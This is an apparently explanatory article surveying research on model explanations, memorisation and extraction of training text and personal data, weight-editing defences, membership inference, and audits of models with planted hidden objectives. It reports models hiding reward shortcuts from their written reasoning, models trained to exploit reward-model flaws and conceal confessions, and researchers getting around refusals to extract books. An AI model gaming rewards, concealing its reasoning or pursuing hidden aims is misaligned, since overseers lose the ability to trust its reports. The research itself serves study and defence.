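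The average includes the 5% to 15% of explanations that were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve into the men. Explanations were least helpful on moral dilemmas like this one, where the average normalised gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. For several small models, the explanations of moral choices made predictions worse.

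These results are compatible with the hidden biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found. In the McNemar example, the model made the same decision on 940 of 1,000 pairs. A reader who saw an explanation that left out gender, and so expected gender never to matter, would be right about 94% of the pairs. The explanation would do well on a test of average prediction accuracy, even though it omits the reason the model approved 3% more women. Such an explanation may often be good enough for a patient or customer who wants to know what would change a decision, but it can't support a claim that the model treats two groups equally.

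### What happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning

Instructions about what to write also affect how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Arcuschin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to agree or disagree with political statements while playing a radical Republican. The role raised its rate of agreement by 32 percentage points, and the model mentioned the role in 48% of the cases where its answer changed. When they also told it to keep the role out of its reasoning, the increase was 39 points and the mentions fell to zero.

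Training can have a similar effect without anyone asking for concealment. Models rewarded for good solutions sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) included an analysis of a small training run in which the penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

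In a comparable run where the process that assigned the rewards had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

A company that penalised its hiring model for mentioning race could run into the same problem. The model would probably mention race less often even if its decisions stayed the same, so an auditor would need paired applications to check whether the decisions had changed.

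## Finding the weights behind recited training text

A language model can repeat parts of its training text word for word, which is a problem if the text was private or under copyright. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the weights responsible. They split some of an open model's weights into components, ranked them by how much they matter on average across ordinary text, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The edited model recited 3% of one set of passages that the original had memorized, and 16% of another. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. The experiments don't show that the passages are gone from the weights.

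### How researchers test for recitation

The usual test takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first part and checks whether it continues with the second. Merullo and colleagues used 64 tokens as the prompt and required the next 48 to match exactly. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Because the test requires a model with public training data, they chose OLMo-2 7B. Many other studies use 50 tokens, or about 37 words, for each part.

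The length of the continuation matters because a model can guess a short one it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 passages from articles dated after that data ends. When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model got 7.5% of the training passages exactly right, but also about 1.8% of the new ones. Guessing therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent recitation. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is strong evidence of memorisation.

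Greedy decoding can also miss text that a model has memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The most probable continuation from Llama 1 13B differed slightly from the book, so the model failed the strict test. But the exact wording had a probability of 14%, so software that picks tokens with some randomness would produce it about one time in seven.

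### What models recite

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), by Carlini and colleagues, showed that GPT-2 recited training text even without a prompt, including software licences, code and some personal details. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract eleven copyrighted books from four commercial models. They first had to get around some of the models' refusals. Most attempts produced 10% of the book or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of two books.

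Models recite much less training text in ordinary use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models and searched their entire training data for matches to their answers. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the longest match in an answer averaged 25 to 32 tokens. When it was an everyday sentence, or one resembling the training data, the average was 13 to 18 tokens, which is too short to show memorisation. With no prompt, the models in most cases recited about as much as they did from training openings, but most of this was licences, code and templates. These results are reassuring about accidental leaks, but they give little indication of whether someone could deliberately extract a particular text.

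### Steep for one passage, flat on average

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Loss curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Near a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance δ in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cδ². A move of 0.1 adds about 0.045 if the curvature is 9, but only about 0.005 if it is 1.

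Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because exact recall depends on precise weights and small changes to them disrupt it. These studies measured curvature locally, one example at a time. When Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts, they found that memorisation was instead associated with low curvature.

Suppose a model has memorised 100 passages. Each has a curvature of 9 along its own private direction, which affects no other passage, and a curvature of 1 along a direction that all the passages share. The private direction has the higher curvature for any single passage, but across all 100, each private direction averages only (9 + 99 × 0)/100 = 0.09, while the shared direction still averages 1. Someone who wants to remove recitation without damaging general abilities should therefore look for the directions that are flattest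 on average.

In several earlier cases, averaging hid rare effects, such as words that mattered in only a few texts, but here a low average helps identify the direction behind a recited passage. This method fails when enough texts use the same direction. For example, if 12 of the 100 passages quoted the same speech and shared its direction, that direction would average 1.08 and rank above the general one.

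### Ranking the components of a weight matrix

Measuring the curvature for every pair of weights in a large model is impossible in practice, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It handles one weight matrix W at a time. Let a be the list of activations going into W, and g the gradient at its output, which says how the loss would change if each output number changed. The method has five steps:

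1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and record a and g.
2. Average the products of the entries of a with each other to get a covariance matrix A = E[aaᵀ]. Do the same for g to get G = E[ggᵀ].
3. Find the eigenvectors of each matrix. These are directions at right angles to one another along which the recorded numbers vary independently, and the eigenvalue is the average squared size along each. Call them v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, … for A, and u₁, u₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … for G.
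4. Rewrite W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Each component reads its input along vⱼ and writes its output along uᵢ.
5. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ. Keep them from the top down until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The product λᵢμⱼ estimates the average curvature. It is small if the component's input is usually inactive or if the loss rarely responds to the component's output. Keeping 60% of the curvature can mean discarding most of the components. For example, suppose A has eigenvalues of 4 and 1, and G has eigenvalues of 3 and 0.5. The four products are 12, 3, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 17.5. The first is more than 60% of the total, so the edit keeps it and removes the other three.

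Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. They chose these layers and the 60% threshold by trial on about 500 passages they knew the model had memorised. The method needed these examples for setup, but it doesn't need a list of everything to be removed.

### What the edit removed

Before any editing, layer 22 activations from memorised passages were 23.1% stronger than those from other text along the bottom half of the eigenvectors, while activations from other text were 26% stronger along the top tenth. The difference is one of degree, since both kinds of text produce activations along both ends of the ranking.

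They then compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual weights to switch off. It learns from a list of passages to forget and a sample of text to leave alone. One test set had about 500 other passages from the same training data as that list. The other had 512 famous quotations, which neither method had used, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each. The table also includes a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks a matrix's components by size and uses no text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

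| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations completed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those on its list but left most of the quotations intact. The model edited this way also tended to produce nonsense when prompted with a memorised passage, repeating the word "measure" over and over, whereas the K-FAC version usually wrote something sensible.

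The strict test overstates how well all these methods work, because one changed token in 48 counts as a success. If a match of at least 75% counts as recitation, the K-FAC version still recited 8.8% of the training passages and 23.8% of the quotations. Eight tokens is also short enough to guess sometimes, although a famous quotation is harder to complete by chance than an ordinary sentence because its wording is fixed.

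The SVD edit ignores curvature but does almost as well as the K-FAC edit, so the K-FAC edit's success is weak evidence that curvature explains memorisation. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the two rankings overlap, but they didn't test this directly. The K-FAC edit had a clearer advantage in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, which completed 27.7% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

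The K-FAC edit also did better than SVD in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of the pictures. No general rule can predict random labels, so the classifier had to memorise them. Both edits cut its recall of these labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. After the K-FAC edit, it gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with 58.9% after SVD and 10.5% before either edit. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

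Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) checked the idea in small networks in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, where they could calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC's approximation. They trained one image classifier on real pictures plus 500 pictures of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy on real pictures stayed near the maximum, while accuracy on the noise fell from 100% to below 30%. The same procedure in the last layer didn't separate the two at all.

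Bernstein and colleagues also tested a second classifier, with 10% of its pictures mislabelled. When they included those pictures in the data for measuring curvature, the separation across the whole network broke down. This could be a problem for language models, because nobody can first remove every memorised passage from the sample. However, such passages would normally make up far less than a tenth of it.

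### What the edit cost

The edited OLMo-2 7B kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning, and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a text containing the answer. It kept only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics.

One mathematics problem asked for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model reproduced the original's working word for word and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Across all such problems, its accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. With BalancedSubnet, accuracy fell only to 61.0% and the model kept more factual knowledge, so its higher perplexity is a misleading guide to which edit did more harm.

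Even the reasoning results are mixed. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on true-or-false logic puzzles but fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects.

The edited model retained common facts best. It could still name most countries' largest cities, but its score for naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. This fits the averaging argument, because a fact that appears in many texts contributes to the average more often. The model could also still continue some famous passages, including "We the People of the United States" and the Bible verse about the pearl of great price, though a few examples don't establish a pattern.

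The bottom of the ranking therefore contains everything the model seldom uses, not only recited text. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, links the loss of arithmetic ability to earlier findings of narrow features for adding particular ranges of numbers. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 is one example. But Merullo and colleagues caution that a seldom-used component could also be part of a precise calculation, such as the clock method of addition, and store no answers. Curvature alone doesn't distinguish private details from obscure but useful facts.

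### Whether memories have a location

Researchers disagree about where a model stores memorised text. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found memorisation spread over many layers and components, but with larger gradients in the lower layers. One attention head in those layers seemed especially involved and attended mainly to rare words. The researchers could make the model unlearn paragraphs by retraining only the weights with large gradients.

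*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), by Huang, Yang and Potts, argues that a model may rebuild a passage from the same features it uses for language in general, rather than store it in dedicated weights. On this account, removing the passage without making the model worse will be very difficult. In *Guess or Recall?* (2025), switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation and preserved performance.

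In the most recent of these studies, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced how memorisation developed in the Pythia models, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. The lower layers were the most involved, and changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in those layers, stopped the finished model from reciting.

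These results conflict less than they seem to. A passage goes through every layer on its way to the output, so an edit could stop the model from reciting it even if the edit is far from where the passage is stored. Merullo and colleagues got their best results in layers 23 to 25, but that doesn't show that the memories are there. Goodfire claims only that large groups of memories occupy a common region of the curvature ranking, and leaves open whether memories belong to any particular layer or attention head.

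Eichin and colleagues also found that the rest of the training data kept pushing the model away from passages it had seen more than five times, so it needed the repetition to retain them. The other data hardly pushed the model away from passages it had memorised from five or fewer appearances, because the directions for these passages were nearly at right angles to the other updates. This supports the idea of private directions. It is also a concern for privacy, since a private document may appear in the training data only once or twice.

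*Memorization Sinks* (2025) proposes choosing in advance where a model will store memorized text. During training, each sequence activates its own set-aside neurons as well as the shared ones, and the memory of that sequence tends to collect in the set-aside neurons. This would avoid having to search for it later, but it can't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

### Whether the text is gone

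A big advantage of the curvature edit for privacy is that it needs no list of secrets. A company can't list every private passage in trillions of tokens of training text, and BalancedSubnet's result on the quotations shows how much a list can leave out. But the edit can't target one person's text. Bernstein and colleagues say their version weakens memorised material in bulk and doesn't let anyone choose which items to delete.

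Less recitation also doesn't prove that the text is gone. Merullo and colleagues tested only greedy decoding, so a passage that the edited model would still produce one time in seven could count as suppressed. A model may also retain text that it is unlikely to recite even in many attempts. Cooper and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's predictions for *The Da Vinci Code* with its predictions for a newer book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

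Changing the prompts can bring back some of the text. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average exact match from their edited model rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They do not claim to have fully removed the memorization, and they expect some of it to return after further training.

Further training has led other models to reproduce memorised text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and got it to produce parts of *New York Times* articles from its original training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning increased the share of books that models reproduced by 2.5 to more than 15 times. However, its measure counts matches of only five words, which Cooper argues is far too short to distinguish memory from chance.

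The hardest test of erasure so far uses text whose location in the weights is known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained two OLMo models on details of invented people in six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own 5% of the weights eligible for the experiment. Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the information. When the researchers restricted a simple unlearning method to the weights assigned to the details, it erased them well and resisted the attacks, but they knew which weights to change only because they had chosen them before training.

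## Names, email addresses and phone numbers: remembered or guessed

A language model that completes a person's email address correctly may have stored the address during training, or it may have built it from the person's name and a common pattern. The output is the same either way, and a feature attribution would probably point to the name in both cases, so neither would show which happened. The difference matters for removing the address, because a guessed address isn't stored in the model.

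Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how much of the apparent leakage is guessing. Nearly all of the models' correct answers came when the prompt contained most of the address or phone number. The models also did about as well on details that weren't in their training data. But these were small, older models, and other studies report leaks that are harder to explain as guesses.

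### Measuring how much the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of memorisation:

- **Verbatim:** the prompt is the text that came just before the address in the training data, and the model continues with the address.
- **Associative:** the prompt gives only information about the person, such as "The email of Tilda Quorn is".
- **Extractable:** the prompt is a general request for email addresses or phone numbers and names nobody.

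A lucky guess can satisfy any of these definitions. To allow for this, the researchers calculate a cue score for each prompt and target:

cue = length of the longest string of characters found in both / length of the target

Capitals, spaces and punctuation don't affect the score. An email address gets separate scores for the parts before and after the @, leaving out endings such as ".com", and its overall score is their average, weighted by length.

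Suppose the prompt is "name: Tilda Quorn, email:" and this invented person's address is tilda.quorn@gmail.com. The prompt contains all ten letters of "tildaquorn" in order, and "email" shares four consecutive letters with "gmail", so the cue score is (10 + 4)/15, or 0.93. If her address were zebrapiano83@gmail.com, the first part would share at most one consecutive letter with the prompt, and the score would be (1 + 4)/17, or 0.29. A model could easily guess the first address but would almost certainly have to remember the second.

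### What the models recovered

The three models had 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights. They were trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages, so Luo and colleagues could check what was in the training data. The team collected up to 2,000 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number in each of 32 languages.

In the verbatim test, the prompt was the preceding 100 tokens. The largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average cue score was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. In many successful cases, the prompt already contained a fax number or extension that differed from the correct number by only a digit or two. Among prompts with cue scores below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language.

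However, the largest model completed one Belarusian address with a cue score of 0 and one English phone number with a score of 0.20, and it had probably memorized both.

The associative test produced even fewer successes. Across six ways of wording the prompt, the largest model recovered 172 email addresses, or 0.06%, and 143 of them were Gmail addresses. The part before the @ was usually the person's name. Only three of the 172 were also among the addresses recovered verbatim. The few phone numbers the models recovered were all in Russian, and in each case the prompt included an email address containing the same digits.

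The model could have memorised an address that was also easy to guess, so a high cue score doesn't prove that it guessed. A comparison with 16,826 cases from outside the training data gives stronger evidence. At each level of the cue score, the model recovered these new details about as often as those it had trained on. If it had relied mostly on memory, it should have recovered the training details clearly more often.

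For the extractable test, the researchers generated 20,000 texts per language for each kind of detail. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, in each case about 0.3% of those it generated. Luo and colleagues call this leakage negligible, partly because many of the addresses were general ones beginning with "info" or "service". That reason is less reassuring for the phone numbers, although some may have matched real ones by chance.

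### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A model may retain traces of a text that it can't reproduce. Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest method measures the model's loss on the text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is below a threshold, because models usually predict their training text better than new text.

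Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, which is the chance that a random training text scores as more familiar than a random new one. Suppose two training texts have losses of 1 and 2, and two new texts have losses of 1.5 and 3. The training text has the lower loss in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

Luo and colleagues ran eight membership inference methods on texts containing email addresses, and their AUROC scores were mostly between 0.50 and 0.60. With the threshold set so that the methods wrongly flagged 1% of new texts, they correctly flagged only 1.3% to 1.7% of the training texts for the largest model, slightly above the 1% expected from guessing.

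### Evidence of real leaks

These results don't show that current models are safe. Even among these three models, the smallest completed 111 addresses verbatim and the largest completed 527. The researchers used only the models' outputs, tested verbatim and associative recall only with greedy decoding, and didn't study personal data introduced by later fine-tuning.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that the Pythia models memorise personal information and that people can obtain it without a complex attack. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) found many more leaks in GPT-J, an open model released in 2021 with 6 billion weights. They tested it on 3,333 email addresses from a public collection of messages from the energy company Enron. GPT-J completed 353 addresses when prompted with the preceding 50 tokens, and 537 when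 prompted with the preceding 200.

When the prompt gave only information identifying the person, no test in the study recovered more than 68 email addresses. A model that mostly guessed from names should have done nearly as well with the name alone as with 200 tokens of context. The difference suggests that the model remembered addresses, although the longer context may also have contained more clues. GPT-J also completed 161 phone numbers. Nobody can work out a phone number from a name, but some of these prompts may have contained similar numbers.

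Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron messages. The average cue score was 0.77 for the 333 addresses it recovered verbatim and 0.55 for the others. This difference is about half as large as in their own largest model, so memory may explain more of GPT-J's recoveries.

Guessing can also affect privacy. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) defines personal data in a model as a learned link between a person, a property and a value that someone can recover by questioning the model. Staufer notes that models can infer demographic attributes from general clues such as word choice. A model could therefore reveal something about a person that its training data never stated.

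### Three ways of removing personal data

Researchers have tried to remove personal data by changing a model's neurons, weights or connections. They start from the model's behaviour on many private details, so their claims about which parts are involved in leaks are global.

**Privacy neurons.** Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, fine-tuned three models on English texts about invented people. The models then leaked these people's details when asked about them in any of six languages. To measure leakage, the researchers gave each token of a private detail a score of 1 if the model ranked it as the most likely next token, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average of these scores is called the mean reciprocal rank.

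They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to predicting the private details and selected those with consistently high contributions. They called a neuron universal if it was selected for every language, and language-specific otherwise. The two groups together made up 2.7% to 4.5% of each model's neurons. Switching off the universal neurons reduced leakage the most.

An earlier method that used only English texts to find privacy neurons cut the leakage score by 23.2% for English questions but by 10.0% to 13.8% for questions in the other languages, so testing it only in English would have overstated the protection.

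**Private Memorization Editing.** Ruzzetti and colleagues change the weights so that the model gives a harmless substitute in place of each detail:

1. Prompt the model with training text and collect the personal details that it recites.
2. For each detail, choose a substitute such as "mail@domain.com" and calculate the final activations that would produce it.
3. Estimate how much each layer contributes to the original final activations.
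4. Change the feed-forward weights in every layer so that each layer supplies its share of the new activations.

The fourth step has to change the response to the recited passage without changing the response to ordinary text. Along a single direction, the formula reduces to

change in response = (new value − old value) · k²/(c + k²)

where k is the strength of the passage's activation along that direction, and c measures how much a sample of Wikipedia text uses the same direction. If k is 1 and c is 0, the edit makes the full change. If c is 9, it makes only a tenth of the change. So the edit has most effect along directions that ordinary text seldom uses, which resemble the low-curvature components that Merullo and colleagues removed to reduce recitation.

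Private Memorization Editing worked with shorter prompts as well as with the 200-token prompts used to make the edit. GRACE, a competing method that corrects activations at one layer, seemed almost as good on the 200-token prompts, cutting GPT-J's leaked addresses from 537 to 7. But with 50-token prompts, the model edited with GRACE still leaked 313 of the original 353 addresses, compared with one after Private Memorization Editing.

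In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) edited the connections between parts of a model. They fine-tuned six models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They then made pairs of prompts that differed in one personal detail, for instance by changing "arrested in Berlin" to "arrested in New York". They compared the model's activations on the two prompts to score how much each connection helped the model predict the original detail.

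They did this separately for names, locations and race (which included nationalities). They listed the top 1% or 5% of connections for each category, then set the connections on all three lists to zero or to their average value. They measured leakage by recall, the share of the personal details in the fine-tuning data that appeared in 10,000 texts the model wrote from an empty prompt.

The table gives results for all three methods. The leakage measures are different, so the rows don't show which method is best.

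| Method and model | Leakage before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | Mean reciprocal rank: 0.60 → 0.46 | 22.7 → 25.4 |
| Privacy neurons, Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean reciprocal rank: 0.62 → 0.43 | 16.9 → 17.7 |
| Private Memorization Editing, GPT-J | Details recited with 200-token prompts: 866 → at most 5 | 10.88 → 10.89 |
| PATCH, GPT-2 Large | Recall: about 11% → 1.8% | 9.1 → about 10 or less |

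The GPT-J row covers email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses, edited together. The small rise in perplexity is impressive, but the method needs access to the training data and changes every layer. It also can't handle secrets that have no standard format, such as a remark that reveals someone's illness.

Privacy neurons leave much more leakage. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.43 means the correct tokens are still often near the top of the model's list.

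The PATCH paper's abstract reports a fall in recall of up to 65%, but its results section reports falls of 80% to 86%. Hughes and colleagues also combined PATCH with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example. This brought recall below 1% but raised perplexity much more for some models. With GPT-2 Large, about 80% of the personal details that still appeared were from the training data, so an attacker would obtain fewer details but could be more confident in them.

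### Whether the edits found memories

Private Memorization Editing and a related earlier method both treat a correct completion as evidence of memorisation. Luo and colleagues object that the model may have built the email address from the person's name. If so, an edit that suppresses the address hasn't located a memorised copy of it, and could instead be adding an exception to the model's general way of constructing addresses.

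In Private Memorization Editing, Ruzzetti and colleagues spread the change over every layer because earlier methods for locating memories had been a poor guide to where to edit. The method isn't designed to find where a detail is stored, so its success in suppressing leaks, like the curvature edit's, is weak evidence of where the model kept the details.

The privacy neurons have a similar problem. In one of the records used to find them, an invented person named Hiroko Sasaki has the address hiroko_sasaki@outlook.org. A model that has learned this format from other records could rank many of the right tokens highly without remembering her address. Dong and colleagues found that email addresses consistently had high leakage scores, while the scores for jobs and phone numbers varied more between languages. Testing the models on new invented people would show how much of the score came from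 guessing.

PATCH partly guards against counting guesses as leaks. Before fine-tuning, Hughes and colleagues sampled 50,000 texts from each model and excluded any personal details that appeared in them, which removes many common names and places. But a detail counts as leaked if it matches the fine-tuning data, whether or not the model links it to the right person, so "Romanian" could count even though the word alone reveals nothing about anyone. The edited connections may also help the model handle names and places in general. Editing them could damage that ability, and perplexity might barely change because most words in a judgment are not names or places.

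A better test would use details with low cue scores, such as the zebrapiano83 address. After the edit, the researchers could also ask the model for the addresses of people it had never encountered. If the model no longer recited stored addresses but could still construct plausible new ones, that would be much better evidence that the edit had affected memory and not guessing.

Many cases of leakage may still have parts in common. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have directions in activation space that raise the likelihood of outputting personal information across many prompts.

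Models can also leak memorised information in words slightly different from the training text. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites a filter that blocked every exact repetition of training text, but small changes in the style of the prompt still brought out memorised information.

### Explanations that reveal training data

Explaining a model can also create a privacy risk. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that feature attributions can reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if every record came from a patient with the same disease.

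The experiments used classifiers, not language models. One kind of explanation was the gradient, which scores each input feature by how much a small change in it would affect the output. Training tends to move a classifier's decision boundary away from the training examples, so the classifier is confident about those examples and small changes to them have little effect. A record from outside the training data is more likely to be near the boundary, where the scores tend to vary more.

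An attacker can therefore add up the squared differences between the scores and their average, and answer "member" if the total is below a threshold. Scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 give a total of 0.02, while scores of 2, −1 and −1 give 6. With a threshold of 1, the attacker would conclude that only the first record was in the training data. In experiments with artificial data, though, the link between scores and membership disappeared when the records had few features.

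SmoothGrad, which like LIME explains a model's output by altering the input many times, leaked less information in tests. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to its use of artificial inputs unlike the training data. But such inputs can also make explanations less faithful, as Slack and colleagues showed when they fooled LIME and SHAP, so explanations that leak less may also be less accurate.

Explanations that show the training records with the most influence on a decision posed the greatest risk. They disclose training data directly, and the explanation of a training record's result often showed that same record. In some cases, the researchers could reconstruct almost the entire dataset by asking for many such explanations. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities were at particular risk.

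*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) presents further attacks that use feature attributions to identify individual training records with few false alarms. *DeepLeak* (2026) cites evidence that global explanations can also reveal whether a record was in the training data, and that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a private input from its Shapley values. So a company that publishes an explanation for auditors can't assume it is harmless just because it describes the whole model.

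*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's attention patterns, which researchers often examine to explain its output, to identify texts the model was trained on. A small classifier separates these texts from new ones using measurements of how attention changes from layer to layer and how it responds when tokens are deleted, replaced or added. On seven kinds of text, the classifier's average AUROC for three Pythia models was 0.83 to 0.87, while methods that used the models' outputs averaged between 0.53 and 0.70.

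So near-chance results from a model's outputs alone, like those of Luo and colleagues, don't rule out traces of the training data inside the model. But the two studies used different models and texts, and AttenMIA's classifier was trained on texts labelled as training data or new. The classifier may have learned other differences between the two groups, such as subject or date.

Every layer of the Pythia model that Zaree and colleagues examined contained some information about whether a text was in the training data, and the attack worked best when it combined all the layers. Removing duplicate texts from the training data made almost no difference to the attack. The attack needs access to a model's attention patterns, which anyone can get by downloading an open model.

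## Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A language model can also have an aim that its answers rarely reveal. Researchers trained one test model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. Even a completely accurate explanation of its answer to anyone else might not reveal this aim. Trustworthiness, defined so that researchers can test it, therefore means that a model pursues the aims it appears to pursue, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

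Researchers test whether auditors can detect a hidden objective by planting one in a model and giving the model to investigators who don't know what the objective is. The investigators' conclusions can then be compared with the planted objective, whereas most global explanations have no correct answer to compare them with.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues published a test of this kind in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward model and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. If it overrates long answers, for example, the language model can raise its score by padding. Three of the four teams that investigated the language model identified the hidden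 objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

This is encouraging, because training had taught the model to hide what the teams found. But with one model and four teams, we can't tell from the count how much interpretability tools contributed, compared with asking good questions or searching the training data. The teams also couldn't repeat the game, since they now knew the answer. In a later game, the task was to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and access to the models' outputs alone wasn't enough.

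An AI investigator can start each audit afresh. Bricken and colleagues tried AI investigators on the model from the 2025 test, and Sheshadri and colleagues later extended the approach to a much larger set of models.

### Planting 14 behaviours in 56 models

Each of the 56 models in AuditBench is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation is about specific legislation.

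Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictitious model, PRISM-4, showed the behaviour, then told these models they were PRISM-4.

At this stage, the models often revealed their planted behaviours when asked. To prevent this, the researchers used an automated attack to collect these confessions, had another language model rewrite them so that they no longer revealed the behaviour, and trained on the rewritten versions. A stronger form of this secrecy training also penalised the original confessions. Combining two planting methods with two hiding methods for each of 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

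The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target and change the target's standing instructions, and it usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten candidates for the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if a separate model judged any of them correct. It had 16 attempts at each target with each tool.

A real audit would be harder. The investigator knew there was something to find, and it could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Every model in the set had a hidden objective, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

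### Which tools helped

Three of the tools change how the investigator gets text out of the target:

- Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, without any sign that it is in a chat.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own answer.
- Prefilling fixes the opening words of the target's answer.

Each had a basic version, in which the investigator wrote the prompts itself, and an assisted version, in which a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. The table gives the average success rate over all 56 models. Petri is a separate automated auditor whose transcripts the investigator could read. Honesty steering adds a direction that researchers had computed from pairs of honest and dishonest answers to the target's activations.

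| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three basic tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
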